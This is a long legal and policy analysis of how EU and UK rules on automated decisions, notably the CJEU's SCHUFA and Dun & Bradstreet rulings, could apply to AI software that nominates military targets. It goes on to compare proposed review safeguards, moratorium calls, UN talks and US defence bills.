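SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

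The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU worked through the article's three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating a probability about a person.
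2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition, since it was an automated form of profiling.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", which was enough.

The first condition matters most because the outcome depends on which act counts as the decision. If it is the bank's refusal, Article 22 may not apply, because a bank employee took part in it. But no human took part in producing the score, and the court held that the score is itself a decision when the bank draws strongly on it.

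The court also reasoned that if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the scoring and the decision between them.

The ruling allows this kind of credit scoring only if one of the exceptions applies. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute provides one, and that court had already expressed serious doubts about whether it does.

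A 2023 commentary published on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, finds it less clear that a score can be a decision, and points out that the conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. That description is fair, but it oddly implies that if two banks bought the same score, whether it was a decision would depend on what their staff did with it. The functional argument about targeting software has the same consequence, and it is hard to see how any test of real influence could avoid it.

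### What the person is entitled to know

The CJEU considered what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because software run by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances as too weak. The agency cited trade secrets and told her little. The score it disclosed showed very good credit, which didn't explain the refusal.

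The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step wouldn't satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The main purpose of the explanation is to let the person challenge the decision.

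If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally excluded access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

A reviewer of target nominations could use an explanation of this kind. For example, being told that "He would have fallen below the threshold without the evening near the launch site" could show the reviewer that three indicators came from one event, which a list of the indicators might not show.

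### The AI Act and British law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Some proposals for military targeting also involve a second person. The AI Act doesn't require the two people to use separate evidence, so both could confirm a match from the same bad photograph.

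These duties do not yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The list includes biometric identification, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also mentions credit assessment and law enforcement.

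The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. But EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text among member states seems to have dropped that change. In spring 2026 the proposal was still under negotiation.

The UK has already rewritten its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who assesses that involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also relaxes the old prohibition by letting organisations automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request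 and allow them to contest the result. Stricter limits remain mainly for sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions.

The test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it is applied, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO published draft guidance on the new provisions on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026). It does not appear to have issued a final version.

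Ministers can decide by regulation, with parliament's approval, whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. This could settle borderline cases, but it could also let a government count a very brief check as meaningful.

The same section of the Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services, the agencies whose work most resembles targeting. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". B. had such an opportunity for about 20 seconds with each name.

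### The military exclusions

None of these laws gives people a right to human review when an army is considering them as targets. The GDPR doesn't cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, or what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It might still cover an army's payroll, but it almost certainly doesn't cover the choice of whom to attack. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the armed forces set aside people's data rights where defence purposes require it.

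British police remain subject to the rules but can postpone the safeguards for reasons including national security. They may act on an automated decision first if they reconsider it as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Reconsidering a decision afterwards might work for a police watchlist, but it would be useless for an air strike.

The AI Act's preamble justifies the military exclusion on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. This would be more convincing if international law had an equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. The duty to verify targets is in some ways stricter than anything in the GDPR, but one can read it as allowing a machine to verify them, and it sets no test for when a human's approval is only a formality.

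### SCHUFA's reasoning applied to a target score

No author or state appears to have publicly proposed applying the SCHUFA reasoning to target scores. Human Rights Watch comes close when it calls for ensuring that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated", but it doesn't base this on the ruling.

If a court applied the three conditions to the man with the phone, calculating his score would be profiling, which the GDPR defines to include predictions about a person's behaviour, location or movements. The score could count as a decision, as OQ's did, and a strike would clearly affect him significantly. The court would then have to find out how strongly the reviewers drew on the score.

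If B. described the approval of junior targets accurately, a high score led to approval in almost every case where the person was male, so the score was the decision. If analysts independently examined the basis for each suggestion, as the IDF says, the score was not the decision. The ruling can't establish what happened in Gaza, but it shows which facts matter. To prove that its software only advises, an army could publish how often reviewers reject a nomination and what they examine before deciding.

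A high approval rate wouldn't prove that reviewers of targeting software were simply following the score, since a careful reviewer with good software also rejects few nominations. The CJEU didn't face this problem, because the Wiesbaden court had already made its finding about the banks. For targeting software, planted errors could show whether reviewers were checking the nominations or just following the score.

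The argument about divided responsibility is the easiest to apply to military targeting. An intelligence unit that supplies a list can say, as SCHUFA did, that others make the decisions. The commander who receives the list may not know why the software chose a name or even, as reportedly happened in Israel, that software was involved. If the score counted as a decision, the people who build the model and set its threshold would also be making targeting decisions. They would need the authority to make them and would have to be able to explain the result.

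### Protections that depend on the person scored

The ruling helps OQ because of the rights that follow from it, most of which require her participation. An army can't offer a suspected fighter the same rights. He can't object unless he knows that software has listed him, and if the army tells him, he can hide. The reviewer can't ask the man with the phone, who could explain in a minute that he runs a bakery, or that the phone belongs to his cousin.

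Civilian procedures are also slow. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won before an Austrian court in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce that judgment when the CJEU ruled on her case more than five years later. Both could still get a remedy after these delays, because a company that has wrongly refused a loan or a phone contract can provide one later. Human review of an automated decision helps the person affected only if the decision can still be reversed, so a review after a strike can help only people who might be targeted later.

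A person killed by the strike can't seek a remedy. The GDPR doesn't protect the personal data of the dead, so his relatives would need some other basis for a claim, and they might have no way to learn that a score was involved.

Armed forces could allow a similar review without making their software public, because the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* doesn't require publication. They have stronger reasons for secrecy than a credit agency, since an enemy who knew that changing phones raises a score would stop changing phones. But an army could show the features, thresholds and error rates to a judge or inspector with security clearance. Starting a case would be harder. CK brought hers because she knew that someone had refused her a contract. A person scored by targeting software may not know it, so a military equivalent would need a body that could open cases without waiting for a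 complaint.

### Whether human review legitimises bad systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) challenges the assumption behind all these rules. Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial software without fixing it, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

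For the first claim, Green relies on research in which people followed bad outputs, overrode good ones and got little reliable help from explanations. Two cases illustrate the second claim. A judge in Wisconsin sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a commercial risk score whose workings Loomis couldn't examine. The state's supreme court allowed this in 2016, partly because judges remain free to disregard the score, so the judge's role helped to justify the software. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed the arrest on sloppy detective work.

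Both patterns have parallels in targeting. Because a human approves each target, a system that lists people as targets is not an autonomous weapon under current definitions, even if the approval adds nothing. Officials called the attack on the school at Minab human error, regardless of how the target had been selected.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) questions the same assumption in recent American proposals for AI in government, where human review is becoming the default safeguard.

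The evidence on human oversight is arguably more mixed than Green concludes. The West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice when they could check an aircraft against a guide, and airport screeners who did well on planted images were also better at finding real prohibited items. People can catch a machine's mistakes if they have independent evidence and somebody tests their performance. These findings limit Green's claim, but they don't help a reviewer who has only a minute and the software's own summary.

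Another reply is that a rule against token review denies it legitimacy. Under the regulators' test, an employer whose staff approve everything the tool recommends has made an automated decision and owes the applicant the corresponding safeguards. The rule works only if someone investigates. The ICO found employers whose human involvement was not meaningful, but by then the tools were already screening applicants.

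A weak check can also be better than none. Even B.'s check could stop an attack on a woman carrying a listed man's phone. Green, who doesn't argue for removing the human, wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and obtain approval through a democratic public review before adopting the system.

This remedy would suit armed forces better than the individual rights in the GDPR, because it happens before the system scores anyone and doesn't require the target to take part. Full public review is unlikely for a system that selects targets, but a parliamentary committee with security clearance could ask for the error rate in conditions like those of the planned operation, and for the share of planted errors that reviewers caught when working at the intended pace. Its approval would have to specify a range of thresholds and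 a minimum time per target. Otherwise an officer who was short of targets could later lower the threshold, and the system in use would no longer be the one the committee approved.

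## Procedures proposed for human approval of nominated targets

Military commentators disagree about whether human checks make it safe to let software nominate targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite some who think it is unsafe, especially when there is too little time to correct mistakes. John Tramazzo replies that "staffs and commanders will (and must) always vet and validate targets". He is both stating a duty and predicting that people will fulfill it, and the testimony from Gaza is a reason to doubt the prediction.

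Many of the concrete proposals for ensuring that staff do what is required of them come from two lists. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) contains its 16 recommendations on decision support and draws partly on an expert consultation with the Geneva Academy. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, which 49 specialists helped to write. Both rest on expert opinion rather than trials with reviewers. The ICRC's list does not include a minimum review time, a cap on nominations per reviewer, a second approver or errors planted to test reviewers, so the case for those measures has to come from other sources.

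In their UN submission, *Views of members of the scientific community and civil society*, Dorsey, Bo, Bode and colleagues (2025) explain that the details of approval procedures matter because people tend to treat the software's errors as harmless. People assume that later human checks will catch the errors, but those checks are often superficial. The submission calls for safeguards but doesn't specify them.

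### Limits on uses, data and thresholds

The earliest safeguard is to use the software only for tasks and places in which it has been rigorously tested. The ICRC recommends this, and wants armies to ask first whether they should use such a tool at all. The AutoPractices Project adds that developers should record which region the training data came from and make sure people read the record. Maven's models were less accurate in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, which shows why this limit is necessary. It adds no time to each nomination, but it could keep a system out of a new theatre for months while testers collect local data.

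Limits on use can also erode. In the Perry World House article, the engineer Zena Assaad and the lawyer Jessica Dorsey describe how Maven began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. They argue that such a shift calls for a new legal review. They also accept that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed a formal review, because the main problem was how the army used them. An approval therefore has to define the permitted use narrowly, for example as "may suggest people for investigation" rather than "supports targeting", which would permit almost anything.

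Limits on data can be more exact. The ICRC asks for reliable, representative data that include civilians' movements and behaviour, and warns that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts and the enemy adapts. An army could go further and stop any record from counting towards a nomination if nobody has confirmed it within, say, three years. Software could enforce this instantly, but analysts would have to recheck old records, and the rule would achieve little if they could renew an entry simply by clicking "confirmed".

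A commander would then approve the score threshold for a particular area and period, as several writers recommend. Armed forces can tie a number to a level of command, as the United States and some of its allies have done with the casualty cut-off value. But Dorsey warns that commanders may rubber-stamp attacks below the cut-off. Reviewers might similarly assume that anyone above a threshold the commander has signed is a proper target. The order setting the threshold should therefore state how many wrong listings the commander expects, and it should expire. Each change to the threshold would take about an hour of staff time, and each nomination almost none.

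### Showing the evidence and finding more

The reviewer's screen should show where each piece of information in the nomination came from, how old it is and how uncertain it is. The ICRC wants users to be able to see how current the underlying data are and how much weight the system gave them. The AutoPractices Project suggests displaying the combination of data points that produced the target. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they could see its sources, which modestly supports the idea.

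Reading a date takes seconds, but opening the original record may take minutes. More information can also make the screen harder to use, particularly for tired staff working with several systems at once. Alerts about old data are easy to bypass, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike, so a block on overdue targets would be safer.

Next, the reviewer would look for a second source. The ICRC says that nobody should base a legal assessment solely on the software's output, and that users must cross-check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. Cross-checking is the most valuable safeguard because it can add information the software lacked. The West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice when they had a guide to check it against.

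Requiring a second source is the slowest procedure. New imagery of a building might take minutes or hours, and finding someone who knows the man using a particular phone could take days. The delay makes the requirement tempting to drop, and the Israeli army reportedly relaxed its own for Lavender. Dorsey describes target lists so long that staff skip verification altogether. Even a reviewer who follows the rule may accept a second report that repeats the first, so an army should require newer, separately collected evidence.

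Reviewers could also write down their own judgement before they see the score. The evidence that this protects them from anchoring is mixed. It might also help with estimates of civilian casualties, since Dorsey warns that a program's early estimate may influence a commander even after new information contradicts it. Writing an estimate first takes a minute or two. It becomes a formality if reviewers know that every file is a nomination and write "target" each time, but the record would still let an army measure how often the software changes their minds.

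### Time, second approvers and reasons

The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. Nadibaidze and colleagues think a general speed limit on targeting decisions may be unrealistic given current military trends, but say that limits must apply in populated areas. Neither specifies how many minutes a decision should take.

If an army required two reviewers to spend 15 minutes each on every nomination, a thousand nominations a day would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people on duty at all times. The team in the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises had 20 people, who also had other work. At a thousand nominations an hour, the army would need 500 people on duty. A minimum review time therefore seems practical at the pace of the first day in Iran, but not at the pace the US Army hopes to reach.

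A reviewer can easily defeat a timer by leaving a file open and looking at something else. A cap on nominations per shift may work better, since nobody gains by finishing early. Thirty-two reviews of 15 minutes fill an eight-hour shift, so a cap of 25 would leave some time for difficult cases. Commanders short of targets could still get around the cap by assigning untrained staff as extra reviewers.

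The AutoPractices Project's toolkit suggests having several operators review targeting decisions, as in two-person approval. If two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of wrong nominations, but work from separate evidence and make unrelated mistakes, together they will miss only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), or 8 out of 50 wrong nominations instead of 20. If both read the same database entry, they may still miss nearly all of the 20, despite doubling the reviewing time. A lawyer adds knowledge of the rules but will be misled by the same entry. Assaad and Dorsey also insist that people keep the authority to question or override a recommendation when time is short. A junior second reviewer may lack that authority in practice.

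Under British data protection guidance, reviewers should log their reason whenever they override software. In targeting, where overriding the software means rejecting a name it nominated, that rule alone would make rejection more work than approval. Reviewers should therefore give a reason for approving too, a step that neither the ICRC nor the toolkit spells out. A useful reason would cite one fact, its source and date, and the innocent explanation that the reviewer ruled out. The main argument for this step is that it removes an incentive to approve, and it would add perhaps two minutes. Copied text, a drop-down menu or a reason written by a language model would defeat the purpose.

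### Testing reviewers and stopping the system

False files planted among the real ones show whether reviewers notice mistakes at their normal working pace, provided the false files aren't easy to spot. If 3 per cent of the files are planted, they take up about 3 per cent of reviewing time. The ICRC asks developers to test, at an earlier stage, how people use a system, including whether they rely on it too much. The AutoPractices Project wants independent audits so that armed forces don't depend on vendors' claims.

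The toolkit also recommends logging the targeting process and keeping something like an aircraft's black box, which would document what happened during use or how the people involved saw it. The ICRC wants reviews after use to cover both the software's reliability and how users responded to it. Neither measure has to delay a strike. Without such records, an army may be unable to say whether AI was involved in a strike, as happened to US Central Command in 2024. The main weakness of these measures is that they depend on what investigators choose to find out. If investigators record that a building was destroyed but never establish who was inside, almost any system will look accurate.

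The ICRC says that if reviews reveal a problem with reliability, legal compliance or safety, there should be a process for suspending the system until it has been modified, retested and re-reviewed. The AutoPractices Project would have a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts help decide whether to pause or discontinue the system. Neither sets an error limit. Nadibaidze and colleagues list the error rates that armies are willing to accept as one open question.

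Even with a limit, the decision to suspend a system can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and auditors find 8 mistakes in a random sample of 100 approved nominations. The true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent, so a commander who wants to keep the system can argue that nobody has proved a breach. It would be safer to suspend the system unless the audit shows that the rate is below the limit, which would allow only one mistake in a sample of 100. Suspension in the middle of a campaign is disruptive because a whole headquarters may depend on the software, so the unit that needs targets shouldn't make the decision.

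### What armed forces are known to do

Some of these procedures already exist in part, although much of the evidence comes from former staff and anonymous officials. Armed forces may have others that they keep secret.

| Safeguard | Closest known practice |
|---|---|
| Limits on uses and data | A US intelligence agency reportedly requires a fresh check of targets every three to five years, but often missed it |
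| Command approval of thresholds | The US and some allies have used cut-offs for expected civilian deaths; none is known for scores |
| Source, date and uncertainty | A US platform reportedly warned users about outdated intelligence |
| Second source | The Israeli army reportedly required one or two human-derived sources for Lavender, with exceptions |
| Judgement before the score | None known in targeting |
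| Minimum time or cap | None known in targeting |
| Second person or lawyer | Israeli procedures and NATO targeting include several approvers and legal advice |
| Reason for approving | No specific rule known for software nominations |
| Planted errors | Airport security, but no known use in targeting |
| Logging and audit | Armies investigate some strikes; no known routine audit of software nominations |
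| Suspension at an error limit | US operators switched off failing algorithms in exercises; no published limit |

Most of the safeguards that armies are known to use add another person or document, and few test whether the person is checking anything.

### An old address meets all eleven

Suppose the software nominates the man with the phone mainly because a nine-year-old database entry lists his address as a house used by an armed group. The group left years ago, and he now lives there above his bakery.

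The limit on uses allows the nomination because the army has tested the system in towns like this one. A limit on old data would remove the entry, and his score might then fall below the threshold. But if a commander has waived that limit for the first week of the campaign, the approved threshold would not exclude him, because the software scored the old entry as though it were current.

The reviewer now sees "nine years old, never rechecked" beside the address. That could be enough to stop the nomination, but the reviewer might overlook it if it is the fortieth such warning of the day. Writing down a judgement before seeing the score adds little, since the reviewer forms it from the same file. A second source is more promising. Footage from that morning shows customers queuing outside at six, which gives the reviewer a good reason to doubt the entry, though it doesn't prove that the nominated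 man is a civilian. An analyst's summary from last year would have confirmed the address, but only because the analyst took it from the database.

The 15-minute minimum gives the reviewer time to ask for the footage but doesn't require anyone to do so. Without the footage, the second reviewer and the lawyer would probably agree with the first reviewer, because all three would have read the same entry. The first reviewer might hesitate to approve the target if required to type "lives in a house the group used nine years ago" as a reason.

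The remaining safeguards work on other cases. Testing this team last month with planted files that contained old addresses might have shown that it tends to miss such errors. The log and audit could explain his death afterwards, and a suspension could protect the next person whose file lists an outdated address.

Only four of the eleven safeguards could directly stop this strike: the limit on old data, the display of dates, the second source and the written reason. Of these, only the second source can reveal who uses the house now. An army that could adopt only two safeguards should probably block old records and require recent, separate evidence. These two are less effective when the error is in recent data. If his cousin carried the phone near the launch site last night, every date in the file is current, and the footage of the bakery doesn't show who had the phone.

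### The objection that delay costs lives

Armed forces want faster targeting partly because a slow decision can also kill people. If a rocket crew is about to fire, a 15-minute review may allow the rocket to hit a family across the border. A commander whose troops are under fire faces the same problem, and the people waiting for help may not see a lengthy review as the cautious choice.

This is a good argument for a faster procedure in those cases, but not for skipping checks on targets when the decision can wait. Many checks also require more staff rather than more time, because teams can review different nominations at the same time. Old records can be blocked automatically even in an emergency.

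Software also saves time that can be used for human review. The ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* notes that these systems can analyse vast amounts of data and produce recommendations in seconds. If the same work used to take hours, an army that adds a 15-minute check is still much faster than it was. The ICRC argues that greater speed can itself endanger both combatants and civilians by raising the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

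A check will still let some real targets escape. Suppose an army has 100 nominations, of which 90 are right. A second-source check stops 8 of the 10 wrong ones, but the delay lets 9 real targets get away. An army that uses a well-calibrated cut-off of 0.9 implicitly treats a wrong listing as nine times as bad as a missed target. If a missed target counts as one unit of harm, the check prevents 72 units and causes 9. At a cut-off of 0.5, which weighs the two mistakes equally, the check would prevent 8 units and cause 9, so it would narrowly fail. These numbers are invented, but an army that rejects a check because of delay should be able to supply its own. It should also count the people who would have died beside the wrongly listed men, and consider that it may find an escaped fighter again.

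Officers under pressure to produce targets could misuse a fast emergency procedure by calling everything urgent. To use the procedure, an officer should have to name the expected attack and the time by which the army must act. If most nominations in a week went through the emergency procedure, someone outside the unit should find out why.

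## Proposals to extend human-control rules to the whole kill chain

An army can drop its own minimum review time in the first week of a war, which is the main reason to want rules that other states, or at least a legislature, can hold it to. Some proposals would stop armed forces from using AI to nominate targets, at least for now, while others would let them continue under conditions.

### Three options for diplomats

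Blanchard and Bruun describe three ways for states to deal with decision-support systems: include them in the talks on autonomous weapons, open a separate process, or take no specific approach.

Adding decision-support systems to the existing talks would let diplomats use what they have learned in a decade of discussing how people work with automated weapons. Besides the risk of an overloaded agenda, Blanchard and Bruun see a problem in the talks' technology-neutral approach. The talks cover weapons that fire by themselves, with or without AI, whereas the concern about decision support is largely about AI and the data it needs. Diplomats could therefore miss what regulators have learned from AI in health care and policing, and neglect the surveillance that supplies the data.

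A separate process could cover the whole kill chain. States could hold it within the General Assembly's work on military AI, at the REAIM summits (international conferences on responsible military AI) or in a working group under the Geneva expert group. They would first have to agree on its scope and find money for new research.

If states took no specific approach to targeting software, they would discuss military AI in general and expect the results to influence that software too. This option is flexible, but Blanchard and Bruun expect it to produce fairly high-level results without detailed measures. An officer couldn't use a principle such as "humans remain responsible" to decide whether 20 seconds is long enough to review a name.

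They consider all three options defensible and think the choice depends on political appetite, but they recommend that states consider a dedicated process.

### Calls for a halt

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (2026), Article 36, the NGO that coined "meaningful human control", calls on states to stop using AI "as a basis for target recommendations" until international rules exist. It says those rules should prevent AI from serving as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

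The NGO Article 36 also wants people to have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. A person could hardly exercise that right against an enemy intelligence agency that has intercepted their calls. It might work better against a company that holds their location data, and Article 36 wants companies to protect the right.

Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots seek an immediate moratorium, under which armed forces could not use AI of any kind, generative models included, "as the basis for targeting decisions". States could lift it once they had ensured that:

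- the systems don't use unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights;
- people control the systems at a speed and scale they can mentally keep up with;
- life-and-death decisions are deliberate and informed, not automated in practice;
- all systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

The last condition could turn the moratorium into a ban. Human Rights Watch itself argues that tests can assess AI systems only partially and that opacity makes their failures hard to trace. If "explainable" means someone can follow how a model turned its input into its output, much of today's software would fail the condition indefinitely. If it means a reviewer can see the evidence behind a nomination, some systems might pass.

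Some states reply that AI could help protect civilians. Article 36 answers that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh the harm seen in real conflicts, where the pattern so far is more attacks with little human evaluation. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but the evidence that AI caused the increase in attacks is also weak. A halt on target recommendations would at least let armies use software that looks for children near a house. The moratorium's wording is broader and might prohibit such software if calling off an attack counts as a targeting decision.

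### The case against new international rules

The ICRC takes a middle position. It wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but its 16 recommendations on decision-support software would let armies keep using it under certain conditions.

Others think existing law and national policy are enough. The duty to take feasible precautions already applies, and an army can change its own procedures much faster than diplomats can amend a treaty. Officials also argue that the software helps people decide. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee in May that Maven's engineers had worked directly with soldiers to build tools that "amplify human judgment". He also reported a fourfold increase in users and said targeting took less time to synchronise. The growth in use shows that staff find the software useful, but it doesn't measure whether they judge targets better with it.

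The law doesn't specify how much checking is enough, so each state would decide for itself, usually in secret. The states with the most advanced systems have the most to gain from a lenient standard.

### Where the international talks stand

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons produced a text in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes it as a definition of such weapons that nearly 130 countries accepted, and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The expert group's mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so it doesn't cover a program that gives an officer a list of names. The December 2025 draft's call to mitigate automation bias would fit that officer's situation well, but it addresses users of autonomous weapons.

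The review conference that November extended the talks to 2028 without committing states to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. The convention's consensus rule lets any one country block an agreement, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The Associated Press reports that the two countries resisted because they want more freedom to develop such weapons.

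No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records broad support there. The Assembly's separate resolution on military AI also covers decision support. It passed in 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The Netherlands, one of its sponsors, had told delegates that the subject had become more relevant over the past year, according to a UN transcript.

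Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, now saw it as the start of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Israel and the United States have the targeting systems best known to the public, so the large majority in favour is little indication of whether a rule would apply to those systems.

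The resolution set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. It asked the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to write a factual summary afterwards, rather than a draft agreement. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States stayed away. Many participants argued that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement and raise the risk of escalation and civilian deaths. Participants considered a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information, among other options. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and participants agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful.

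In the autumn, the UN adopted a resolution on military AI for the third year in a row, again initiated by South Korea and the Netherlands, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), from the Korean government's news site. The next step appears to be a "structured dialogue".

REAIM has done no better. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of about 80 states signed the recommendations of its third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain. The recommendations weren't binding, and one merely asked governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail.

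### Bills and a hearing in Washington

The proposals closest to becoming law are in the United States, where the House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomy beyond autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee's 2027 defence bill would require guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The requirement would specifically cover target development and recommendations to engage.

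Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, told the magazine this would be a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. Bill Bender, a retired air force general, supports oversight but fears that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

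According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, and the Senate committee had passed its own version. The provision will take effect only if both chambers approve a final text that includes it. Even then, the Pentagon would write its own guidelines.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, is stricter. It would classify target recommendation for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" use of AI. Before forces could deploy such a system, an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defence would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and a legal review, and that it kept logs good enough for an investigation. The Pentagon would have to name an accountable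 decision-maker with the "practical ability" to override the system. It would also have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

This proposal comes closest to requiring that the people who use the software have information and authority. But it sets no minimum time per target, and it requires access to the basis for a recommendation only as far as "technically feasible", which could exempt the most opaque systems. The notice covers only the first deployment of a category of system, so an officer could later lower the score threshold without telling Congress.

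On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives that can't pass bills, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio reports. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including speakers from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch but none from the Pentagon or its suppliers. Republican congressman Rob Wittman had earlier expressed confidence that a human is in the loop during strikes, in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. He and the witnesses can both be right, since a person may be in the loop without having much control.

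| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it would require | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's halt | AI as a basis for target recommendations, until rules exist | Traceability and disclosure of functions and harm | States that accept it, and companies holding data |
| Human Rights Watch's moratorium | AI as the basis for targeting decisions, until states meet the conditions | Immediate openness about AI's role in the use of force | States that accept it |
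| ICRC recommendations | Legal assessments that rest solely on the software | Testing, training and cross-checks | Nobody, unless states adopt them |
| Existing law | Attacks on civilians and disproportionate attacks | Feasible precautions | All parties to a conflict |
| House bill | Nothing directly | Guidelines for systems that recommend or influence | The Pentagon |
| Senate bill | Deployment without senior approval | Tests, logs, an accountable person and notice to Congress | The Pentagon |

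### What counts as the basis of a decision

Both calls for a halt depend on the word "basis", and an army could comply with some versions of that wording without changing anything. The IDF already says that a person's inclusion in Lavender can't be the only ground for targeting him, so it could argue that AI is not "the basis" of its decisions, or even the primary basis. "A basis" is harder to evade, but it might also cover a program that translated one intercepted call. "Materially influence", the phrase in the House bill, would probably cover that program too, but such breadth matters less in a bill that only requires guidelines than in a ban.

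An alternative test is whether a target would have come up for review without the software. This test would cover Lavender, but it would also cover an image-recognition model that finds a tank in an open field, where anyone can check the result by looking.

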